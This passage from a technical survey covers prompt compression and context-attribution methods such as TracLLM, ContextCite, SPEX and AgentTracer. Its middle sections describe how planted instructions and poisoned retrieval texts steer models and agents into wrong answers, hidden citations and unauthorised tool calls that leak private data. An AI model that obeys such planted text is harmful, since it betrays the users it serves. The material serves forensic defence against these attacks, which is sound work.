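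Public skills average about 46 tokens of description and 2,796 of body. SkillReducer shortens the bodies with a language model rather than ddmin. The model sorts the paragraphs, condenses the rules, and moves examples and background into separate files that the agent can open when needed. This cut the bodies by 39.0% on average. After allowing for the files that agents do open, Gao and colleagues estimate a 26.8% reduction in total input tokens in the best case.

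Gao and colleagues tested the effect on the agent's work with five model-written tasks per skill. The average score was 0.684 without the skill, 0.722 with the original and 0.742 with the compressed version. Compression left 86.0% of skills at least as good as before. They suggest that shorter instructions distract the agent less. The gain is small, however, and in two other comparisons on 50 skills each, the compressed versions scored slightly below the originals (0.909 against 0.921, and 0.926 against 0.939).

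When a cut failed, the removed example had typically also served as a rule. For instance, if every example in a skill writes dates as 2026-10-07 but the skill never states that this format is required, moving the examples to another file also removes the rule.

The tool uses the same tasks to decide which paragraphs to put back, so these scores are not an independent check. This probably affected the average only slightly, since only 38 of the 600 skills went through this repair. Gao and colleagues also tested the compressed skills on a separate benchmark, SkillsBench, and all 87 tasks passed. But 86 passed with no skill at all, so the benchmark could hardly have detected a loss from compression.

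Compressed skills transferred to other models better than the shortest few-shot prompts did. On five models, they kept 94% to 99% of the original skills' performance, measured so that gains on one task don't offset losses on another. The difference is plausible because SkillReducer keeps all the text it recognises as a rule and lets the agent access the rest, while DD-FSM deletes any text not needed for its two inquiries.

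### Inputs the search has not seen

*Over-reduction* means cutting text that the test inputs don't need but later inputs do. Suppose a prompt for answering questions about leave has a rule for part-time staff, and 5% of questions come from part-timers. If the search tests each cut on the same two random questions, there is a 90% chance that neither involves a part-timer. The rule then looks useless, and ddmin deletes it, even if the search runs each question twenty times.

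To detect whether a shortened prompt has lost text that only some questions need, the investigator can hold some questions back from the search, then run the full and shortened prompts on them and look for cases where only the full prompt succeeds. If 5% of questions need the deleted text, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran SkillReducer on skills written by an automatic optimizer and scored the resulting skills on held-out benchmark tasks. The table shows their scores averaged over three models.

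| Tasks | No skill | Full skill | After SkillReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.723 | 0.775 | 0.727 |
| Research mathematics | 0.415 | 0.433 | 0.399 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.409 | 0.501 | 0.506 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.544 |

SkillReducer shortened these skills by only 9.2% but removed nearly half their benefit. The benefit almost vanished on web search, while spreadsheet skills lost none. Bai and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, and their skills contained less padding than the public skills SkillReducer was designed for. Even so, SkillReducer had checked and repaired each skill on 40 to 80 trial runs, and this did not prevent the losses on held-out tasks.

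Their own tool, SkillZip, avoids the problem by not testing. A language model lists every rule, condition and output requirement in the skill, and a program then merges the ones that say the same thing. A warning that appears in three places is merged into one, but a rule that appears only once must stay, however rarely it applies. The compressed skills were 31.2% shorter than the originals and scored 0.577 on average. This protection for rare rules depends on the language model listing the rules correctly. The method also can't be used to identify useless rules, which a search with tests does well.

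A search can keep its tests and still guard against over-reduction by dividing the inputs into three groups. *EfficientSkill* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) used 20% of its tasks to propose changes to a skill, 10% to decide which changes to accept, and the remaining 70% (280 tasks) for a single final test. On spreadsheet tasks, the instructions for Claude Opus 5.5 shrank from 1,521 words to 785, and the model still passed 88.6% of the final tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 58.2% to 72.5%. The method also rewrites rules and moves code into helper scripts, so deletion alone doesn't account for these results. Shah and colleagues recommend repeating the pruning for each new model.

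The final group of tasks has to stay unused until the end. If an investigator sees a failure there and restores a sentence to the prompt because of it, those tasks have become part of the search, and the next check needs new ones.

Even a test on 280 tasks can fail to detect the loss of a rare rule. If the rule matters for 1% of the tasks, deleting it affects about three of them, and Shah and colleagues put the standard error of their pass rates at up to three percentage points, or about eight tasks. An investigator can do better by going through the deleted sentences, writing one input for each deleted rule, such as a question from a part-timer, and running it with both versions of the prompt.

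## Tracing injected text in a long context: TracLLM

After an attack, an investigator needs to find every planted text, because any one left behind may produce the same wrong answer again. Wang and colleagues built TracLLM for this situation. It returns the K spans that contributed most to an output, where the investigator chooses K, rather than one small sufficient set. One such set would be enough for an engineer who only needs a shorter prompt that works.

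TracLLM considers two kinds of attack. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In *knowledge corruption*, the attacker adds false statements to a database that a pipeline retrieves documents from. The investigator already has the wrong answer, perhaps from a user's complaint, and wants to know where it came from.

### Keeping the best K groups

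TracLLM halves text as bisection does, but it keeps several groups at a time:

1. Halve the input, then halve the halves, until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group for its contribution to the output.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. If every group left is a single span, stop. Otherwise halve each group that has more than one span and return to step 2.

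With K = 1, this is ordinary bisection. With K = 5, a search of the 200-paragraph staff file goes like this:

| Round | Groups scored | Paragraphs per group | Paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 or 13 | 60–65 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 30–35 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 15–20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 5–10 |
| 6, if needed | 6–10 | 1 | 5 |

Each round scores about 2K groups. The groups shrink from roughly n/K spans to one, which takes log₂(n/K) halvings, so the search needs about

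2K × log₂(n/K)

group scores. For n = 200 and K = 5, that is 10 × log₂ 40, or about 53. The exact number is between 48 and 58, depending on how the odd-sized groups split. This looks close to the floor of 32 tests for finding five spans among 200, but a single score can take many runs of the model.

### What one score costs

Wang and colleagues score a group in three ways. Leave-one-out removes the group from the context, while *single text contribution* (STC) keeps only the group. The third score is the *Shapley value*. To compute it, the tool puts the groups in a random order, adds them to an empty context one at a time, and records how much each addition raises the probability of the original output. This increase is the group's *marginal contribution* in that order, and the Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. The tool estimates this average by sampling 20 orders.

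One order of ten groups takes about ten runs, so 20 orders take 20 runs per group, and the whole search takes more than 1,000. Applying the Shapley method directly to 200 paragraphs would take 4,000. The group search also sends less text because it leaves out groups it has already discarded. For each order, it sends the model about 2,200 paragraphs in total, compared with 20,100 for the direct method. On stories averaging 18,409 words, TracLLM took 645 seconds per output, and the direct method with 20 orders took 4,280.

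All three scores use the probability of the original output. For services that return only text, Wang and colleagues compare the new answer with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. This worked well on GPT-4o-mini, where the search found 90% of the malicious passages, compared with 86% on Llama-3.1-8B using probabilities. However, the attacker's answers in these tests often differed greatly from the right ones. BLEU would work less well on the staff file, since "15 days" and "25 days" share half their words.

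### How pruning can split a pair

In the earlier example, the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie needs both the Alice–Bob text and the Bob–Charlie text. Suppose these two texts fall into different groups.

Under STC, neither group supports the answer alone, so both score about as low as the six irrelevant groups. If chance decides which five of the eight groups survive, both texts survive the first round with probability 5/8 × 4/7, or 36%. In each later round, when five of ten groups survive, the probability is 22%. Once the search discards one text, the other can no longer support the answer.

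The Shapley value avoids this. In half of all orders, the Bob–Charlie group comes after the Alice–Bob group and completes the argument, raising the probability of the answer from near 0 to near 1. In the other half, it comes first and adds almost nothing. Its average contribution is therefore about 0.5, well above that of an irrelevant group.

Still, averaging has halved the score of a text the answer requires. Wang and colleagues correct this by averaging only the largest 20% of the marginal contributions, which they call *denoising*. With 20 orders, that means averaging the four largest, and both groups then score close to 1.

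Denoising helps more when an attacker plants several copies. If any one of five groups can produce the output alone, a group contributes only when it is added before the other four, which happens in a fifth of the orders. Its average contribution is therefore 0.2, while the average of the largest fifth of its contributions is close to 1. On one question set with five planted documents per question, denoising raised the precision and recall of the Shapley version from 0.78 to as much as 0.90.

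However, denoising also inflates the scores of irrelevant groups, because it keeps only their highest contributions. If such a group's contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of all 20 will be close to zero, but the average of the highest four will be about 0.13. A planted text with a smaller effect than that could easily be missed.

In the staff file, the memo and the pair of paragraphs 40 and 163 fall into three different groups of 25. If the model's behaviour is strictly yes or no, the memo's group has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two groups have 1/6 each. Denoising with 20 orders raises these values to about 1 and 0.74. The search keeps all three groups, so it can find both the memo and the pair in one run, whereas ddmin would stop after finding the memo.

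Because no scoring method is best in every setting, TracLLM runs the whole search once with each of three methods and gives every span the highest of its three scores. A span scores zero in any search that didn't return it, and TracLLM doubles leave-one-out scores because they tend to be small. Taking the maximum helps keep a span that only one method can detect, but one mistaken high score is then enough to list a span that didn't contribute to the output.

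### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every span in a set T* of responsible spans if three conditions hold. First, the output must occur either exactly when *all* of T* is present, as with Alice, Bob and Charlie, or exactly when *at least one* member is present, as with copies of the same planted instruction. Second, the scores must be exact Shapley values of a yes-or-no behaviour. Third, K must be at least the size of T*.

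The proof first shows that a group has positive value if it contains a member of T*, because it then changes the outcome in at least one order, and zero value otherwise, because it never changes the outcome. At most |T*| groups therefore have positive value, and K is at least |T*|, so the search keeps all of them in every round.

The tool they tested uses probabilities and samples 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten groups, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. Inputs can also break the first condition, as the staff file does, because its error needs either the memo or a pair of other paragraphs.

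The search can then fail even with exact scores. If the memo were in paragraph 160 instead of 88, it would share a group with the outdated table in paragraph 163, and that group would produce the error by itself. Adding the group with paragraph 40 would never change the outcome, so that group would score zero and the search could discard it. Without paragraph 40, the table has no effect, so the search would find only the memo.

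Discarding text can also cause the mistake that ddmin made when paragraph 120 withdrew the memo. The group containing the withdrawal lowers the probability of the wrong answer, so it will probably get a low score. Once the search drops that group, TracLLM can attribute the original answer to a memo that had no influence on it.

### Results on planted text

Wang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on six datasets and six main models. For prompt injection, they inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, which they split into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they used PoisonedRAG, which planted five false texts per question in databases of millions of texts, and the pipeline retrieved 50 texts per question. Every method returned five spans. Precision is the share of returned spans that were malicious. Recall, which corresponds to coverage, is the share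 of malicious spans that the method returned.

The table shows the results on one dataset of each kind with Llama-3.1-8B. MuSiQue contains questions about long documents, while NQ (Natural Questions) contains questions that the pipeline answers from retrieved texts. Precision and recall are equal on NQ.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | NQ precision and recall | Seconds |
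|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| STC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite (random masking) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

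TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts on NQ. Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts were redundant. The direct Shapley method used only five orders on MuSiQue, to keep its running time similar to TracLLM's. When any one of five texts is enough on its own, a given text has a 67% chance of coming first among them at least once in five orders, close to the measured precision of 0.68. With 20 orders, precision rose to 0.95, but the running time quadrupled.

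The most striking result is that STC matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. It is fast because each of its inputs is a single short passage. But when Wang and colleagues planted one text instead of five, STC's recall averaged 0.84 for prompt injection and 0.78 for knowledge corruption, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 for TracLLM. When they planted two texts that work only together, STC found 14% and 36% of them, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. It seems sensible to try STC first, mask what it finds, and run TracLLM only if the output persists.

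They also checked whether removing the five returned spans stops the attack, this time with three planted texts. For prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 77–96% to at most 3%. For knowledge corruption, it fell from 39–68% to 7–19%. Even without an attack, the model gave the attacker's answer to 5–17% of these questions, so most of the remaining cases were probably ordinary errors.

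Asking the model to cite its sources is a poor substitute for TracLLM in an investigation. GPT-4o's citations identified 88% of the planted texts on NQ, about the same as TracLLM, but only 50% when each planted text also included an instruction not to cite it.

### Choosing K

An investigator rarely knows how many texts an attacker planted. The following results are for K fixed at 5 and varying numbers of planted texts, averaged over three datasets for each kind of attack.

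| Planted per input | Injection precision | Injection recall | Corruption precision | Corruption recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With one planted document and five documents on the list, precision can be at most 0.20, so 0.18 is close to the maximum. Even so, at least four of the five listed documents were not planted. A large K improves coverage but reduces minimality, which matters if the next step is to delete the listed documents or suspend the accounts that posted them.

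The right K also depends on span size. In one experiment on MuSiQue, the reported precision and recall imply that the planted instructions touched about three paragraphs, six 100-word passages or seven sentences. Five spans could cover all the affected paragraphs, and recall was 0.99. Recall was 0.70 for passages and 0.54 for sentences.

If K is too small and the planted texts are copies, the harm is limited because the search still returns some of them. But too small a K can ruin the search when the output needs several texts together. With K = 1, the search has to discard either the Alice–Bob text or the Bob–Charlie text as soon as they are in different groups. The remaining text does not support the answer, so the result depends on chance.

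Raising K adds fairly little computation at first. With 200 spans, going from K = 5 to K = 10 raises the number of group scores from about 53 to 86. At K = 50, the formula gives 200 scores, as many as there are spans. K = 1 was enough to trace the pizza-glue answer from Google's AI Overviews. Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the Reddit page, and the search identified the joke. They used Llama-3.1-8B, although Google's product runs on Gemini.

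If the output persists with all K spans masked, K was too small, and the investigator can search the remaining text again. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten planted instructions and K = 5. The searches stopped after 2.11 rounds on average, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. Like the repeated search for sufficient input subsets, this method can miss a text that works only in combination with one already removed.

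The investigator can remove irrelevant spans from a list of five by testing all 32 subsets with everything else masked. If the list contains paragraphs 40, 88 and 163 of the staff file and two irrelevant spans, these tests would show that {88} and {40, 163} are the minimal sufficient sets. Neither set includes the two irrelevant spans, so they can stay in the file. Even if each test needs several runs, 32 tests are few compared with the search itself.

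### Newer methods and an outside test

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later, faster method from TracLLM's developers. It uses *attention weights*, numbers inside a model that indicate how strongly it draws on each input token as it processes each output token. The method averages the five highest weights in each passage. When there are several planted texts, the model's attention spreads across them and each looks less important, so the method also samples 40% of the passages at random, 30 times, and averages the results. On MuSiQue, precision was 0.99 and recall 0.81 in 21.7 seconds, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 in 403.7 seconds for TracLLM. On HotpotQA, both measures were 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM.

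A user of a closed model can't read its attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues gave the model's input and output to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention weights. For answers from GPT-5, this method found 92% of the malicious passages, and removing the passages it returned cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Elsewhere, models have differed in which sentences affect their answers. A planted instruction that spells out the desired answer is probably an easier case, because almost any model will connect the instruction to the answer.

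An outside test was less favourable to TracLLM. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how much of the accuracy a model gains from its context depends on the top-ranked segments. With Llama 3 8B, TracLLM's top segment alone recovered 50% of the gain, and removing it lost 75%. This was the best combined single-segment result of the four methods. But removing TracLLM's top three segments lost only 38%, and it is strange that removing more text did less harm. All of TracLLM's results for this model are close to multiples of one eighth, so the context may have improved only a handful of answers, which would make the percentages unreliable.

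Trinh and colleagues also compared the rankings before and after training the model further on relevant material. TracLLM's agreement score was only 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. This low agreement matters more for tracing true statements than planted ones, because a model is less likely to already know an attacker's invented answer.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing K by using a detector trained to recognise fragments of injected instructions. It finds the shortest opening stretch of text that the detector flags, marks and removes the last segment of that stretch, and repeats until the detector flags nothing. It then looks for planted data that comes after the instructions. The paper reports that this method located injected prompts more accurately than attribution scores did, partly because attribution scores need a cutoff between contaminated and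 clean segments, which is hard to choose.

However, a detector identifies text that looks like an attack, whether or not that text influenced the output. Wang, Geng and colleagues point out that a detector is also useless against planted falsehoods that contain no instruction.

### Tracing what an agent did

An attack on an agent can cause an action instead of a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 records from memory, three of them malicious. Across five versions of the attack, TracLLM's recall was 0.98 to 1.0, and removing the records it returned cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

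A longer task is harder to test by masking because rerunning it could repeat the damage, such as deleting files, unless the investigator simulates the agent's tools. Attributing one decision at a time makes the problem smaller. *AttriGuard* (2026) classifies each *tool call*, a request by the agent to run a program or use a service, by whether the user's instruction or untrusted text drove it. *CausalArmor* (2026) treats each tool result as one untrusted span and aims to block unauthorised actions such as sending or writing data. A case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first identifies the tool result, an email, that led an agent to send out a private address, and then identifies the planted sentence in that email.

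*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs instead of reruns. It starts from a suspicious tool call and finds the user request that preceded it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which earlier results led to each call, and it checks whether the request authorised the call's action, target and conditions. It then traces the unauthorised calls back to the outside text that triggered them.

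AgentTracer was tested on the logs of 600 successful attacks hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it identified the exact log line where the malicious text entered. On a separate sample of 100 attacks, it was right 94% of the time. The best of seven alternatives, which did not include TracLLM, reached 76%, and the coding agent Codex, reading the logs directly, reached 70%.

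The method needs records of the agent's reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its decisions. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls by time order instead of reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another sample.

They also object that masking can flag legitimate material. An agent can't upload a file it hasn't downloaded, so masking the download may stop a malicious upload even though the download was part of the user's task. A log can help separate authorised steps from unauthorised ones, but it can't establish that a particular email caused the agent to act. To test that, an investigator could find the suspect email in the log and mask it in the context the agent had just before the harmful call. The investigator would then ask the model for its next action several times, without carrying any of them out.

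## Random masking instead of halving: ContextCite, SPEX and bandit search

A halving search uses each result to decide which spans to discard, so one misleading result can permanently eliminate the influential span. Random masking avoids this because it never discards a span. The investigator masks a random half of the spans, records how the output changes, restores everything and repeats with a new random half. After a few dozen runs, an influential span shows up as a difference in output between the runs that included it and the runs that didn't.

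Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied this idea to answers from language models. Their method starts from an answer the model has already given:

1. Keep or mask each span at random, with equal probability.
2. Give the model the shortened input and measure p, the probability that it would produce the original answer.
3. Convert p into log-odds, y = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. After m runs, fit a linear model that predicts y from which spans were present. The weight of each span is its score.

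A sum of weights can be any number, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Step 3 therefore uses log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

For step 4, let vᵢⱼ be 1 if run i included span j and 0 if it didn't. A method called LASSO chooses a baseline b and the weights wⱼ to minimize

(1/2m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term measures the model's prediction error on the runs. The second penalizes every non-zero weight, so spans that barely improve the predictions get a weight of exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

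### A fit by hand

Suppose the input has only three paragraphs: the old memo, a heading that reads "Leave for first-year staff", and a note about the car park. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses four chosen masks instead of random ones, and each paragraph appears in two of the four.

| Paragraphs kept | p | y |
|---|---|---|
| Memo, heading, car park | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Memo | 0.70 | 0.85 |
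| Heading | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Car park | 0.02 | −3.89 |

With these masks and no penalty, a paragraph's weight is the average y with it minus the average y without it. For the memo, this is (2.94 + 0.85)/2 − (−2.20 − 3.89)/2, or about 4.9. The weights for the heading and the car park are 1.9 and 0.2.

The penalty then moves each weight towards zero by 4λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, the memo's weight becomes 4.5, the heading's becomes 1.5 and the car park's becomes 0.

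### Why a few dozen runs can be enough

With 200 spans, the fit has 200 unknown weights, but it can need fewer than 200 runs if most of the weights are zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same reason for using LASSO to score single tokens.

Suppose only one of the 200 spans matters. An irrelevant span would look equally responsible only if it were present in exactly the same runs as the one that matters. With 15 runs, the probability of this is 1/2¹⁵ for a given irrelevant span and about 0.6% for at least one of the 199. Doubling the number of spans would require only one more run to keep that chance about the same.

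If k of the n spans matter, there are roughly nᵏ combinations to distinguish, so the number of runs needed grows with k log n, as does the minimum number of tests in group testing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that gives this rate for LASSO with independent random masks, provided the linear model is correct.

In one ContextCite example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences out of 98, and 32 runs were enough to identify them. How many runs this saves over leave-one-out, which needs one per sentence, depends on the length of the text. Articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences, so 32 runs is about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs. News articles in CNN/Daily Mail average 32 sentences, so leave-one-out needs about the same number of runs.

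### How well ContextCite did

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets (those two and HotpotQA). They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log probability of the original statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Increasing the number of runs to as many as 256 could improve the scores further.

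They also planted a malicious instruction in each of a set of documents and report that ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. It did so in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B, but in 90% and 85% of cases on Phi-3-mini, across two sets of about 20 cases each.

In one of ContextCite's apparent failures, the planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article about a town in New York, and the model did refuse. ContextCite instead attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the planted text, the model still refused, so ContextCite had found a real cause unrelated to the attack.

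A score also depends on which part of the answer the investigator selects. Take the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method scores the second sentence with the first already in place, so the model can work out the age without the source. The source may then get a score near zero even though the age ultimately came from it. When an answer is wrong, selecting the earliest sentence that contains the error is safer.

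### Redundant causes

Random masking can find causes that leave-one-out misses. In the staff file, paragraph 88 produces the error alone, and paragraphs 40 and 163 produce it together. If each run simply counts as 1 or 0, the weight of a span in a long series of runs is the probability that adding it changes the result:

- Paragraph 88 changes the result unless 40 and 163 are both present, so its weight is 3/4.
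- Paragraph 40 changes the result only if 163 is present and 88 is not, so its weight is 1/4. The same goes for 163.

Leave-one-out gives all three a score of zero.

The two smaller weights are harder to detect with few runs. With 64 runs, the standard error of each weight is roughly 0.08, even after the fit accounts for the memo. The largest of the 197 irrelevant weights would be about 0.2 by chance, almost as large as 1/4. With 256 runs, that largest irrelevant weight would be about 0.1, and paragraphs 40 and 163 would stand out. Leave-one-out takes fewer runs than this but would have found nothing.

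More copies weaken the signal quickly. If any one of five paragraphs is enough to cause the error, each matters only when the other four are masked, so its weight is 1/16. The weight is also 1/16 if all five are needed together. In that case, there is a 36% chance that 32 random masks never produce the error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their linear model may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding out a few runs and checking whether the model predicts them.

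Shapley values work better here, giving each paragraph 1/5 instead of 1/16 in both five-paragraph examples. They also average a span's effect over subsets, but they give every subset size equal weight, including the nearly empty and nearly full ones. Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating these values, uses the same kind of regression as ContextCite but weights each run according to how many spans it kept. For 200 spans, the masks that keep exactly one span together get about 50 times the weight of those that keep exactly 100.

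In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, removing ContextCite's top sentences had more effect than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially with few runs, even though Kernel SHAP behaves better in theory. They used ordinary articles, which probably contain fewer exact copies than a text under attack.

### What the weights can't distinguish

Suppose the log-odds of an error are 3 when its cause is present and −3 otherwise. The best linear fit gives each of two paragraphs a weight of 3 whether both are needed to cause the error or either is enough. The two fits differ only in their baseline, so they rank the paragraphs identically, even though the employer has to remove only one paragraph to stop the error in the first case and both in the second.

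The linear model can also attribute the error to text that has no effect in the full input. For example, if the memo in paragraph 88 causes the error only when the notice withdrawing it in paragraph 120 is masked, the memo gets a weight of 3 and the notice gets −3. ddmin made the same mistake with these two paragraphs, but here the negative weight at least draws attention to the notice. LIME, an older method that ContextCite builds on, reduces the problem by giving more weight to runs that mask little of the input.

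### SPEX: searching for combinations

One could add a weight for each pair or triple of spans, but 200 spans have 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the important combinations without listing them all. Its example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two together.

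SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set T of spans:

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

The number F(T) is the strength of the combination T, and its term changes sign whenever one span in T is masked or restored. For the two paragraphs above, the strength of the pair is +1.5 if both are needed and −1.5 if either is enough, so its sign distinguishes these two cases, which the linear weights did not.

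There are 2ⁿ terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each involves only a few spans. It finds them like this:

1. Choose masks so that the terms fall into groups and the runs reveal only the total of each group. In the main experiments there are 256 groups, so many of them contain just one large term.
2. Repeat the runs with slightly different masks. Each change flips the sign of a term or leaves it alone, depending on which spans are in T.
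3. Read the pattern of signs as an identification number for T. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over a noisy line, recovers T even if some of the signs are wrong.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and look for others that they were hiding. Three different groupings provide extra chances to separate two large terms.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting the output for 10,000 new random masks per text. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. DROP is a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic.

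| Data | Spans per input | Approximate runs | SPEX R² | LIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP (words) | 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

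SPEX is clearly more accurate, but it needs far more model runs than a search that takes a few dozen tests. A smaller setting needs only a sixteenth of the runs, or 1,968 for an input of 200 spans, with some loss of accuracy. The experiments used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and a Llama model with three billion parameters for the questions.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley is heading *away* from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" formed a harmful combination. This suggests that the model was answering the familiar puzzle, though the researchers don't report changing those words to check. On the small Llama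 model, SPEX gave many words in the last sentence a negative weight, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX: a cheaper search

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that important combinations of spans usually contain smaller sets that are also important. On two test tasks, when a set of spans had a large term, on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one span also had large terms. Two paragraphs that are needed together fit this pattern, because each also has its own effect when averaged over random masks.

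ProxySPEX therefore builds up combinations gradually. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits *boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. A tree might first separate the runs with paragraph 40 from those without it, then split only the first group by paragraph 163, because that paragraph matters only when paragraph 40 is present. ProxySPEX then extracts the combinations from the trees, and about 200 terms are usually enough.

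Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or about 3,100 to 12,200 for 200 spans. They report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It predicted outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear fit on inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, 256 to 512 words, or 60 to 85 words and image patches. The linear fit stopped improving as they added masks, which suggests that it was missing the effects of combinations. ProxySPEX does worse when a combination matters but its parts do not matter on their own, because the trees then find no useful first split.

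A program can also search the fitted function for the r spans whose joint removal should change the output most, without running the model again. On the staff file, this search could find {88, 163}, a necessary set, and one more model run would show whether removing those paragraphs stops the error.

### Bandit search: choosing masks as the results come in

ContextCite picks its masks at random, whatever the earlier runs have shown. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each mask in the light of earlier results. The name comes from a gambler who has several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and has to learn which ones pay while playing them. Their method keeps an estimate of each span's weight, along with how uncertain that estimate is, and repeats three steps:

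1. Draw a plausible weight for each span at random from its current range.
2. Keep the spans whose drawn weight is positive and mask the others.
3. Run the model, measure the average log probability of the original answer's tokens, and update the estimates.

In the first masks, each span has an equal chance of being kept, as in ContextCite. Later masks keep the spans that seem to support the answer and occasionally include uncertain ones to test them.

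The table shows how much removing the top three sentences lowered the answer's log probability, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B. A larger drop is better.

| Method | 20 runs | 40 runs | 60 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit search | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.362 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.704 |

Pan and colleagues report that bandit search needs up to 30% fewer runs for the same quality, which fits the table, where 40 runs of bandit search beat 60 of SHAP. The advantage is largest at 20 runs. By 100, SHAP is slightly ahead, and it is also ahead when five sentences are removed. Bandit search keeps its lead when the measure is instead the similarity in meaning between the old and new answers.

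The method may handle redundant evidence poorly. Once it has fairly strong evidence that the memo in paragraph 88 supports the answer, it will keep the memo in nearly every mask. Paragraphs 40 and 163 then make no difference, so they will probably score low. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution if it explores too little.

They also argue that the method captures combinations of spans through the matrix that stores its uncertainty. This is doubtful, because the update to that matrix uses only which spans each mask contained. The model's results affect the matrix only by influencing the choice of later masks.

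ContextCite came third in most of these comparisons. Pan and colleagues think that LASSO needs more runs, but tripling the runs from 20 to 60 hardly improved its scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the opposite order for ContextCite and SHAP. The set-ups differ, since Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their own machine and the other methods through a commercial service. Neither paper is a strong enough basis for choosing between ContextCite and SHAP.

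### Moving the runs to another model

Another way to save money is to run a cheaper model. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses a closed model only to produce the original answer, which then stays fixed. A smaller open model computes the probability of that answer for each masked input, and a weighted linear fit turns the probabilities into scores. The method also limits the number of masks and gives more weight to masked inputs that stay close to the original.

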